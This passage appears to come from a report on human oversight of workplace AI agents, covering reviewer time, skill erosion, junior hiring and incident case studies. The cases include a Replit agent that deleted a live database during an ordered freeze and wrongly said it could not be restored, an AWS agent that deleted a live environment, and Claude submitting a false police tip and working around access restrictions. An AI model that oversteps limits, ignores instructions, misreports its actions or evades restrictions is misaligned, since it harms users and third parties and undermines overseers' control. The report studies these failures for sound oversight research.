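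The agent mentioned earlier that used one fly to represent a whole group was supposed to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those averages across the group. The fly it chose happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the result passed the laboratory's test. The team discovered the problem only when it reconstructed what the agent had done.

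The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong." The same method could fail badly on other data. If three flies move at 4, 10 and 16 millimeters per second, an agent that picks the second fly gets the average exactly right, but one that picks the third gets a figure 60% too high. A reviewer who trusted the test result or assumed that the agent had followed the expected procedure would have missed the mistake.

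In another task, the agent had to decide, for each moment of a video, whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging through the air. Ryo first checked a graph of the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong before the agent classifies anything. The agent then had to convert position into speed, smooth out the noise, apply a cutoff and ignore periods when the fly was not walking. Ryo did not insist on a cutoff, but it had the advantage of being visible on the graph.

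Ryo was also skimming, but he knew which sign would reveal a fault. His graph still might not reveal some errors. Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language scientists use, numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between the two without adjusting for this, it attaches every label to the wrong video frame, but the code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible. To check the work properly, someone had to know how flies walk, how the laboratory recorded its data and how the two languages number items.

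Passi and Singh present the graph as an example of real-time monitoring, though they make clear that Ryo had no system for watching the agent work. The example shows that a well-chosen graph makes an analysis easier to check, but it is not evidence that anyone can follow an agent in real time.

Passi and Singh also argue more broadly that vendors and policymakers treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise agents. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, for example, it told users "you're always in control," because the agent would ask before doing anything consequential and they could interrupt it at any time. That promise leaves out knowledge and observation, two of the four components of oversight that Passi and Singh identify.

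The fly experiments support this argument's claim about resources, since checking took far more time and expertise than answering a prompt. They are weaker evidence about authority, because Ryo led the project and his job was to find agents' mistakes. Oversight would presumably be harder for someone with less time and a manager who wants the work approved, but these two cases can't show how much harder.

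### Who checks when managers introduce the AI

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. The researchers chose companies for their variety, including startups, law firms, manufacturers and trucking companies (Faisal, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, 2026), so the results are not estimates for the whole economy. The study distinguishes top-down automation, which managers introduce, from bottom-up experimentation by staff. It is mainly about jobs and productivity, but some of its examples show who checks the AI's work.

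One company introduced an AI tool to help its staff review documents for approval. According to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese article about the study, management hoped to double each reviewer's output and reduce the following year's hiring by more than 90%. Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026) says the company did cut its planned hiring by that much. But management struggled to persuade reviewers to take on twice the work. Some could finish a review in two minutes, while others still needed more than ten. Managers considered offering gift cards to encourage reviewers to work faster.

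In an eight-hour day, a reviewer who takes two minutes per document can finish 240, and one who takes ten minutes can finish 48. The times alone can't show whether the slower reviewers are inefficient or are the only ones reading the documents. A reward for speed would encourage approving documents without reading them as much as it would encourage skilled reviewing. Even if reviewers could reject any document, managers controlled how many documents each person received and how many colleagues shared the work. And if a proper review does turn out to take ten minutes, a company that has already cut hiring will have too few people to do it.

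Top-down projects also depend on experts, who write the AI's instructions and evaluate its output. One employee compared cooperating with such a project to building their own coffin. This is a problem for what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, because an expert who expects to lose their job if the AI gets a good evaluation has a reason to exaggerate its faults or keep quiet about how to fix them. Managers know this, so they may dismiss an accurate warning.

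Objecting can also be risky. Huxiu reports that five of the companies dismissed employees who firmly resisted AI. Their resistance may have had nothing to do with mistakes in the AI's work, but colleagues who saw them leave might hesitate to reject an agent's output.

At another workplace, a supervisor began each day with an AI-generated report on employees' workloads and error rates, and could immediately ask why someone had slowed down during a particular hour. If the wholesaler used such a report, a bookkeeper who spent an hour investigating a suspicious bank account would have to explain the drop in output. That would make it harder for the bookkeeper to refuse a payment, even though the firm had not changed anyone's authority.

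### Who checks when staff bring in AI themselves

Employees who adopt AI on their own initiative are often the only people to check its work before passing it on, and some don't check much. Interviewees described "Claude grenades," long AI-generated material that enthusiastic users send to colleagues. One IT team received seven pages of instructions. Huxiu points out that the sender may spend only seconds on such a message, while the recipient needs more than ten minutes to work out what it means.

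The recipient therefore becomes the overseer, though no one assigned them the job or gave them time for it. Rank probably affects what they can do about flawed work. At one company, the chief investment officer discovered that an AI-generated financial forecast relied on outdated assumptions. Someone in that position can send a forecast back, but a junior technician who receives seven confusing pages from a director may just try to follow them.

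Other employees built software that they could not fully check. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had no programming experience, made a program to monitor filtration rates. A former airport operations manager made one to track vehicles. They learned from Claude that the language they were using was called Python. Both could presumably recognize a sensible result, which the coding studies suggest is valuable, but neither was likely to find a fault that produced plausible numbers. An operations director at a large law firm avoided this problem by abandoning a plan to build a recruitment dashboard with AI. A commercial product cost $30 to $100 a month, and the firm would have had nobody suitable to maintain its own.

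Managers can't oversee AI use that they don't know about. One executive found that employees were reluctant to reveal that AI saved them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. Two partners at a law firm called in a legal assistant, who feared for his job, to ask how he used AI to write better letters than his colleagues. He was unwilling to share his methods. The partners could judge his letters but not how he produced them, and his knowledge gave him some power despite his low rank, much as Crozier would have expected.

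Some companies let employees experiment with AI within limits. They build shared data stores and secure hosting so that sales and operations staff can use AI to query company data or make their own tools. Employees decide what to build, but the team that runs the platform can decide which data those tools can access.

AI can also remove people who used to check the work. According to Neely, one company decided it did not need junior analysts because executives could use AI to query its databases themselves. Those executives also review the AI's answers, with no analyst to point out that a figure looks wrong. One law firm instead had junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together.

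A construction company's project managers used to phone every building site each morning and write up the progress for clients. An agent now does this, which gives the managers more time to discuss important matters with clients. But the managers also learned from those calls what was happening on site. Unless they still speak to the sites for some other reason, they no longer get the independent information they would need to notice a mistake in the agent's report.

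### What the accounts have in common and whom they leave out

The developers and the document reviewers both had more material than they could examine closely, but the studies suggest different reasons. Dhanorkar and colleagues emphasize the limits of human attention, while at the document company, managers also decided how much attention to pay for. Both reasons probably apply. Even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Any employer in that position has to decide what people will leave unread.

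The Claude Code team has made this decision openly. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) explains that the team aims for the least human review time that does not increase incidents or the number of changes it has to reverse. This policy is more careful than rewarding speed with a gift card, because it includes a measure of harm. But it counts only the faults that somebody discovers, so an unnoticed security flaw would make it look as if the team could safely spend less time on review.

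People with enough independence can also choose not to delegate the work. HackerNoon describes interviews with scientists in which concerns about trust and reliability were the main barrier in 79% of cases. The scientists mostly limited AI to supporting tasks such as reviewing literature, coding and writing. One information security researcher said that having to confirm every detail defeated the purpose of using an agent. Scientists can often decide for themselves whether to use one, but the document reviewers' managers had already chosen the tool for them.

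The studies agree that people need to know the subject to check an agent's work, but the studies are not fully independent. Passi co-wrote both the developer interview study and the laboratory study, which may explain why they describe oversight in similar terms. Microsoft and Anthropic also sell agents, and Anthropic interviewed its own customers.

Only two of the 17 participants in the developer study had fewer than four years of programming experience, and one of those was a technical program manager. Two other participants were engineering managers, but the researchers did not compare managers with the people who report to them.

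Anthropic's study included both employees and managers, but it conducted 66 interviews across 58 companies, so at least 50 companies had only one. At those companies, the researchers could not compare a manager's account of a reviewer's work with the reviewer's own. An interview with one of the slower document reviewers, for example, might have explained what the extra eight minutes were for.

Contractors appear mainly as people companies no longer needed. Nine of the 58 companies had cut outsourced work such as software development, customer service or legal services, and one financial firm had dropped more than 100 overseas data and development contractors. Contractors who remain may have even less power than employees to object to an agent's work, since a client can end a contract without dismissing an employee.

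These studies also largely leave out the people who configure agents. The 12 Microsoft developers worked on separate teams with no shared projects, so none of them could describe another's work from a colleague's perspective. Interviews with the team that set up the agent for the developer described earlier could show why the team chose that model and whether anyone has ever asked the team to change the settings.

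## Staffing and skill: who has the time and knowledge to override

An overseer who is free to reject an agent's work still needs time to examine it and enough knowledge to recognize a mistake. The most detailed figures on time come from Anthropic's study of its own workforce. The evidence on knowledge is thinner, and most of it concerns AI tools simpler than agents.

### More output than anyone can read

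Wilmers and colleagues reported in October 2026 that, by that August, Anthropic's agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Employee hours are headcount times 40 hours a week. Agent hours cover only sessions that employees ran themselves. They exclude waits of more than 30 minutes but may include shorter ones, so the agents were not necessarily busy for all six hours.

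The study also estimates how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) gives the figures for four groups in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*. The last two columns of the table show how much of that output a person could read.

| Group | Hours to read one week's output | Most they could read in 40 hours | Most they could read in 8 hours |
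|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | All | 67% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | All | 31% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 93% | 19% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 9% | 2% |

An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would therefore cover at most 9% of the output. Nobody needs to read all of it, since a coding agent writes a lot of intermediate text that doesn't matter once the task is done. But 250 words a minute is a reading speed for ordinary prose, and checking takes longer than reading. In *Looks Fine to Me*, catching and fixing a silent defect in one function took more than ten minutes on average.

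Agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is the bottleneck, but Hochstein points out that they never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Waiting can be a good sign for oversight, because the agent has not yet taken its next action. A company that sees the waiting as waste will be tempted to let agents ask less often.

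Employees also spend more of their sessions managing agents. An automatic classifier labeled 2,000 one-line chat summaries, and the share involving "meta-work," such as planning for other agents, reviewing their work or building dashboards to monitor them, rose from 10% to 22%. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, correctly gives the 22% as a share of sessions, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes it as a share of employees' time. Sessions can vary in length, so converting the figure to time would require more data.

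Staff do some of this meta-work to ration their attention. One engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a cut finger. Staff have responded by building an agent that sorts the other agents' requests.

Whether the unread output does any harm is less clear. Wilmers and colleagues compared agent-written and hand-written code that the same person submitted in the same month to the same part of the project, and found no difference in how often staff later deleted or reversed it. *Who Finishes the Job?* found that agents' code in public projects needed fixing more often than people's. The results may differ because Anthropic's engineers are better at using agents or give them easier tasks. Both comparisons also leave out faults that nobody has noticed yet.

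### How far Anthropic can stand for other employers

Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a "leading indicator" for the rest of the economy. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) had warned ten months earlier that findings about the company's staff probably don't generalize to other organizations. Its engineers get early access to new models, and one employee described an "eternal pressure" to work fast and use Claude for everything. The company also tripled in size within a year, which makes it hard to separate the effects of AI from those of growth.

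Outsiders can't check the results because Anthropic released only totals and charts. Bot Mutiny relays a Guardian article in which researchers questioned the company's motives for publishing the study shortly before an expected stock market listing. The finding that engineers could read at most 9% of what the product writes deserves somewhat more trust than the high ratio of agent hours to human hours, because it is less obviously useful as advertising.

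Some of the findings would hold even if other firms differed greatly from Anthropic. If each engineer at a software company produced a tenth as much agent output as one at Anthropic, reading it would still take 42 hours a week. In finance, a tenth of Anthropic's figure is only 4.3 hours, which an accounts department could manage. The conclusion that people can't read everything is therefore safer for software teams than for a firm like the wholesaler, where the bookkeeper's problem is that the job allows one hour a day for checking.

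### Why automation uses up the skill it needs

A firm can hire more people or give its overseers more hours, but it can't quickly replace knowledge that takes years to acquire. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants, explains why automation threatens that knowledge. A machine takes over the routine work and leaves people to deal with its failures, which are often the hardest cases. But people learned to handle hard cases by doing the routine work, so operators get less practice as the plant comes to depend more on their skill.

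Bainbridge also distinguished this long-term skill from knowledge of what is happening right now. Operators who run a process remember their recent predictions and decisions about it. Someone who only monitors the process has made fewer decisions and so knows less about its current state. For example, a bookkeeper who enters every invoice knows that a supplier sent a replacement order last week and expects a second bill. An equally skilled bookkeeper who only watches an agent enter the invoices may not know whether that second bill is a duplicate.

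Loss of skill can stay hidden for years because former manual operators supervise the first automated systems. Bainbridge reported a concern that these systems were "riding on their skills," which later generations would not have. This is a reason to treat pilot results with caution. The wholesaler's bookkeeper spent years paying invoices by hand, so she is probably the best overseer its agent will ever have. Even if she catches most mistakes in the first year, her successor may not.

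*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents and adds that overseeing them speeds up the decline, which it summarizes as "oversight degrades the overseer." Overseers have to follow a fast, dense record of plans and tool calls while also doing their own work. They tire, start approving by habit and take shortcuts. Because the agent does the underlying task, they also get less practice at the reasoning they need to judge its work.

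Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop. If a vendor treats users' approvals as evidence of success and trains its agents on them, tired users who approve whatever sounds fluent will teach the agents to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. This is plausible, but they do not show that it has happened.

The slogan covers several problems that develop at different speeds. Attention can fall within one session, as it seemed to among Anthropic's testers, and a break may restore it. Skill fades over months and needs practice. The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose are easier to judge when each is matched to the problem it could solve. The right-hand column applies them to the wholesaler.

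| Problem | Proposed remedies | Example at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Compulsory breaks, shared shifts, reviewing related actions in one batch | The clerk and the bookkeeper each check for half an hour |
| Fading skill | Regular work without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks | The bookkeeper enters some invoices by hand |
| Leaning on the agent's answer | Recording one's own view first, answering a question before approving | The bookkeeper looks up the bank account before seeing the agent's entry |
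| Reasons not to object | Separating overseers from those who benefit from approval, dropping output targets | The finance manager stops judging the bookkeeper by the number of payments made |

Vendors would have to build some of these measures into their products, but a deployer can arrange breaks, rotation and targets by itself. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors in the agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a rest or more training. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a firm could misuse the results to evaluate staff. Reviewers who expect to be evaluated this way may object to sound work as well as doubtful work, to be safe.

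Nearly all the remedies also take working time. Anthropic's engineers, who can read at most 9% of their agents' output, would read even less if they spent a day a week coding by hand. A firm that adopts the remedies must either hire more people or run fewer agents, and Mitchell and colleagues do not estimate the size of either change.

They do answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, they argue, whereas an agent asks the user to authorize actions in a plan already under way. That is a good reason to expect more work for overseers, but it doesn't show that overseers lose skill. The paper argues a position and reports no new experiment. Passi is a co-author, so the paper's agreement with the developer and laboratory studies is not independent confirmation.

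### What happens to skill when people use AI

*Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that directly measured whether doctors lose skill after working with AI. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centers, before and after the centers introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the video. In the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). In the three months after, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more procedures.

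Chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But that interval matches a simple calculation that treats all 1,443 procedures as unrelated, so it doesn't allow for the possibility that a few doctors account for most of the fall. The study also had no comparison group of centers without the software. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling anyway. The decline remained after a statistical adjustment for such differences, but the adjustment could correct only for what the researchers had recorded.

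Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have become used to waiting for the software's marker and searched less actively without it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Either would be just as bad for the patient, but a change of habit might reverse within weeks, while lost skill would need retraining.

It does measure the ability to notice something when no machine points it out, which overseers need. Skitka's students had the same difficulty with events their aid failed to announce. The doctors' software was off, so the study provides less evidence about whether they would reject a wrong suggestion.

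AI may affect beginners differently. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with such software later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained without it. They studied only six doctors, using existing records, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the result.

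Randomized experiments on learning avoid some of these problems. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Shen and Tamkin, who asked professional software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterward and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was 0.738 standard deviations, so if the scores followed a bell curve, the average engineer with AI would have scored below about 77% of those without it.

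Screen recordings suggested that the loss depended on how people used the AI. Engineers who used it to understand the code learned about as much as usual, while those who had it do the work learned less. But the engineers chose how to use it, and people who ask for explanations may be more motivated to learn. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned access to AI, so their experiment supports the finding that access reduced learning, but it can't show that telling everyone to ask for explanations would prevent the loss.

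Other trials differ on the overall effect. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an AI assistant raised 211 people's scores on a later supervised test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted a week. The gain was concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts. Another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, found that AI help improved people's immediate results but made them do worse once it was gone, especially if they had asked for solutions instead of hints. These mixed results make it hard to claim that AI always damages learning, but all three teams found worse outcomes among people who let the AI do the task. People who oversee agents are usually in that position, because the agent's purpose is to do the task for them.

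An employer who sees only finished work can't tell who is learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of a programming contest website, notes that two programmers can produce the same work with AI while only one acquires the skill. Its evidence suggests that testing programmers without AI helps show who has learned. A deployer could use such a test before appointing an overseer, much as the Polish researchers measured doctors with the software switched off.

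The trials show that AI can reduce what people learn, and *Looks Fine to Me* found that people who knew less caught fewer defects. Together, these findings are good reason to worry that people who use AI will lose skill and then miss an agent's mistakes. But none of these studies followed people through that whole sequence, so the size of the combined effect is unknown.

### Fewer junior staff

If firms stop hiring beginners, the next generation of overseers may never develop much skill. At Anthropic, the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in mid-2026, and the junior share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of the company's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Outside the technical departments, the junior share barely changed.

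These are shares, so they do not mean that Anthropic employs fewer junior engineers. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes other figures from the study, which show that the company tripled in size in a year while technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the total. For every 100 employees at the start, that implies about 13 junior technical staff and 48 at higher levels, rising to about 24 and 144 after the tripling. The estimate is rough because the dates don't match exactly, but the number of juniors probably rose. Each junior now has about six senior colleagues to learn from instead of four.

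That ratio will become less favorable if hiring continues at the new rate. Hochstein argues that if the whole industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually have no senior ones, which applies Bainbridge's concern about later generations to the job market. A single firm has little reason to prevent this shortage, because training a beginner is expensive and the beginner may leave for a competitor. Hiring someone another firm has trained is cheaper, until too few firms are training anyone. Anthropic has adopted measures such as stock ownership and moving staff into new roles, but Wilmers and colleagues concede that none directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring.

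The trend extends beyond one company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used US payroll records to September 2025 and found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers in those occupations held steady. The comparison accounts for firm-wide shocks but can't prove that AI caused the decline. Customers interviewed by Anthropic also described reduced hiring more often than layoffs.

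Junior staff who do get hired may learn less from their colleagues. A senior engineer told Anthropic in 2025 that it was sad to get fewer questions from junior people, but thought they now got better answers and learned faster. Another employee said that debugging by hand had meant reading a lot of irrelevant material, and that this reading taught people how the whole system worked.

A security engineer gave an example of when that background knowledge is needed. Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way," like the work of a very talented junior engineer. Only someone with experience would have seen the problem, so a junior engineer would probably have approved the proposal even with full authority to reject it.

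Defenders of the new arrangement reply that people can learn judgment in other ways. Anthropic's engineering head told Fortune (2026) that engineers still learn by working in pairs, though they now mostly compare how they use AI tools. Some choose to solve problems without Claude to stay sharp. Working without Claude looks more useful for oversight, because it exercises the programming knowledge that seemed to help people in *Looks Fine to Me*.

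A more radical reply is that people won't need the old skills, because tools will do the checking. One Anthropic engineer said that worrying about getting rusty assumes coding will someday go back to how it was. Anthropic's automated check supports this view, since it caught far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. But recognizing a command that deletes a database requires no knowledge of the particular firm. A tool can't verify that a supplier really changed banks unless somebody gives it access to a reliable record. Somebody also has to judge whether the tool works well, and that takes fewer people than checking every action but at least as much skill.

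### Whether control is gathering among senior staff

Anthropic's hiring favors experienced people. Co-founder Jack Clark explains in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* that the "returns on intuition" have grown because Claude can now run experiments that a senior researcher once needed a large team to run. If one experienced person with many agents replaces a team, the organization also loses the objections that team members might have raised.

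But the workforce study shows who works at Anthropic, not who approves or stops what. It also found that employees who supervise no people now manage several agents each, so the power to start and direct work has become less concentrated. Seniority also doesn't guarantee knowledge of the subject. Employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025, and hiring managers now give less weight to field-specific technical expertise. An experienced engineer in a new department may be as new to the work as the developer who approved Go code after a month with the language.

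Senior staff are short of time too. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss keeps real authority only over matters she has looked into. If reading were the only way to do that, an engineer at Anthropic could be informed about at most 9% of what her agents produce. She could do better by reading selectively, but then whoever decides what she reads has much of the control. Giving the most skilled people the most agents can therefore leave them with real authority over little of the work they are formally in charge of.

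A deployer could find out who actually controls its agents by recording who made each consequential approval, how long that person had worked in the field and how many agents they were running at the time. The wholesaler hardly needs such records, because only its bookkeeper ever paid invoices by hand. It could have the accounts clerk process ten randomly chosen invoices a day without the agent, which would take an hour at six minutes each. The clerk would learn the work, and the bookkeeper could compare the clerk's entries with the agent's to find mistakes that neither employee would otherwise have noticed.

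## Incident reports: who could have stopped the system and who was blamed

After a serious failure, journalists, courts and official inquiries sometimes uncover details that organizations normally keep private, such as who held which permissions and what targets managers set. These details can show who could have stopped the system, which is rarely clear from logs and interviews. But the people involved often have reason to avoid blame, and failures that an overseer prevented seldom become news.

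### An agent with an engineer's permissions

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment," according to four people quoted in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. A service that shows customers what they spend on AWS was interrupted for 13 hours.

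AWS employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the user and gave them the user's permissions. Such changes normally required a second person's approval, but the engineers involved did not need it. One senior employee said that in at least two recent outages, engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable."

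Amazon replied publicly that the cause was a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account) and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected."

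Both sides say the agent had permission to do what it did, and neither says it escaped anyone's control. They disagree about whether to call the incident an AI failure. For oversight, it matters more who gave the engineer those permissions, and Amazon does not say. If an administrator had set up the role, calling it "user error" blames the wrong person. The engineer might still have prevented the damage by reading what Kiro proposed, but the accounts don't establish whether Kiro showed anyone a permission prompt before it deleted the environment.

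Accounts also differ on how often this happened. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false," although it had earlier told the Financial Times that "in both instances" the cause was user error. These statements can both be true if the second incident happened but, as Amazon had also said, did not disrupt a service that AWS customers use. The Standard placed both outages in December, but the Financial Times gave that date only for the one involving Kiro.

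Managers had set a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and they tracked adoption closely. No published evidence connects this target to the outage, and the target rewards using an agent, not approving whatever it proposes. Still, when a company measures adoption but not how often engineers carefully reject an agent's proposals, engineers learn that their managers will ask about adoption.

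Amazon responded with staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems. If the employees' account is right, the peer review partly restored a check that people making such changes normally faced before Amazon began using the agent.

### Senior sign-off

Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours in early March 2026. More than 22,000 users reported problems on the tracking site Downdetector, and Amazon attributed the outage to "a software code deployment" (Fortune, 2026). A briefing note for an engineering meeting described a recent "trend of incidents" and mentioned changes made with generative AI among other factors. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note also listed new uses of AI for which safeguards "are not yet fully established."

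The same note reportedly said junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, asked staff to attend the meeting, which is usually optional. Amazon described the review of the site's availability as "part of normal business," according to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

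The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes Amazon's rule as turning senior engineers into filters. *Looks Fine to Me* gives some support for choosing them, since advanced programmers fixed more of the silent defects than beginners did. Senior engineers can probably also refuse a change with less fear of the consequences.

The rule's weakness is the time that reviews take. Suppose one senior engineer signs off for eight junior engineers, who each make five AI-assisted changes a day. At ten minutes per change, the reviews would take six hours and 40 minutes a day. Unless managers reduce the senior engineer's other work or the number of changes, the senior engineer will have to review faster. The junior engineers may also check less if they expect someone else to find their mistakes, as Cymek's participants did when they shared a task.

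It is also doubtful that the rule would have prevented the December outage. The reports don't give the engineer's rank, and a senior engineer would not have needed a signature. Removing the agent's permission to delete a live environment would have prevented it, no matter how senior the engineer or how tired the reviewer.

### An instruction the software did not enforce

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. He wrote on X that he had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that deleted the application's live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

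Lemkin was the user and the only overseer. He was paying close attention and had clearly ordered a freeze, but the order was only a text instruction, and nothing in the product enforced it. The agent could change both the code under development and the live data. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He did not blame Lemkin. Replit announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones, make restoring data easier and add a mode that let users plan with the agent without it changing anything.

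Lemkin could have kept a separate copy of the data or used a test database, but Replit sold its product to people who were not professional programmers, and many of them would not have known to do this. Replit could protect all its customers at once by changing the product. The wholesaler's bookkeeper would be in Lemkin's position if the firm told its agent in writing never to pay a new supplier but left it able to do so.

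### A false tip that went unnoticed for ten weeks

Lemkin found the damage almost immediately, but Anthropic took much longer to discover what its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had done on July 18, 2026. The model was inventing example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it completed a form suggesting it might have information about a killing.

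The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police's Real-Time Crime Center. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic found the submission on September 28, shut down the testing process and added a validation step for future tests. It told the police on October 7.

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Detection took 72 days and reporting took another nine. A rule requiring companies to notify victims within a day of discovering an incident would have shortened the total from 81 days to 73. Regularly checking which forms the agent had submitted could have saved far more time.

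No published account names a person who was supposed to watch this test. Anthropic was both the vendor and the deployer, so it had nearly every control. Its staff could have limited the agent to copies of websites, forbidden it to submit forms or required someone to approve each submission. The police had only their spam filter and could not stop the agent. They didn't know it existed until Anthropic told them.

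Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this as one of four types of unintended action. In the other three, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that should have required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool. Some cases involved federal, state or local government websites. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

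The company says these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It did not name the affected organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't easily check this assessment. The Philadelphia police accepted that their safeguards had limited the effect but said this did not make the false tip less serious.

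Anthropic attributes most of the behavior to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. It is changing how it trains Claude to make this less likely. It has also cut off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Cutting off access does not depend on Claude behaving well or on a person noticing in time, but the wholesaler could not do the same because its agent needs the internet to reach the bank.

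### Doctors who signed denials in batches

Few AI agent failures have led to court rulings or official inquiries, because agents are so new. Older decision systems have a longer public record, which shows more clearly how an organization can include a qualified person in the process without giving that person anything to decide.

The US health insurer Cigna used software called PxDx to compare the tests and procedures on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two did not match Cigna's list, the software flagged the claim for denial, and a company doctor signed off. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported from internal documents that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said doctors could submit 50 denials at a time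 in ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If doctors had spent five minutes on each, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 78 doctors for the two months. Whoever designed and staffed the process had therefore decided that doctors would not read the files. A conscientious doctor could have opened a few but not reviewed them all.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx used simple sorting technology rather than AI, that it sped up payment for routine tests, and that it did not deny anybody care because the review came after treatment. The last point is accurate, but a patient whose insurer refuses to pay may receive the bill. Cigna's documents also assumed that only about 5% of people would appeal a denial.

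A company can learn little about its mistakes from a low appeal rate. One patient who appealed was a doctor, and he eventually got his test paid for. Others may not have known they could appeal, or may have decided that a small bill was not worth the effort.

Patients brought a proposed class action in California. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed, including the argument that their insurance plans required a medical director, not an algorithm, to decide whether care was necessary. The ruling did not establish that the allegations were true, but it shows that a signature may not satisfy a contract that promises a person's judgment.

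### Case managers with a target

Cigna's doctors had too little time to disagree with the software. Case managers at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurance group UnitedHealth, reportedly had a reason not to disagree with theirs, an algorithm called nH Predict. It estimated how many days each patient would need in a nursing home to recover after leaving hospital. The case managers handled patients with private plans under Medicare, the US insurance program mainly for people over 65.

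Ross and Herman (2023) reported in STAT's *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* that managers wanted staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length the algorithm predicted, and later within 1%. Former employees said staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

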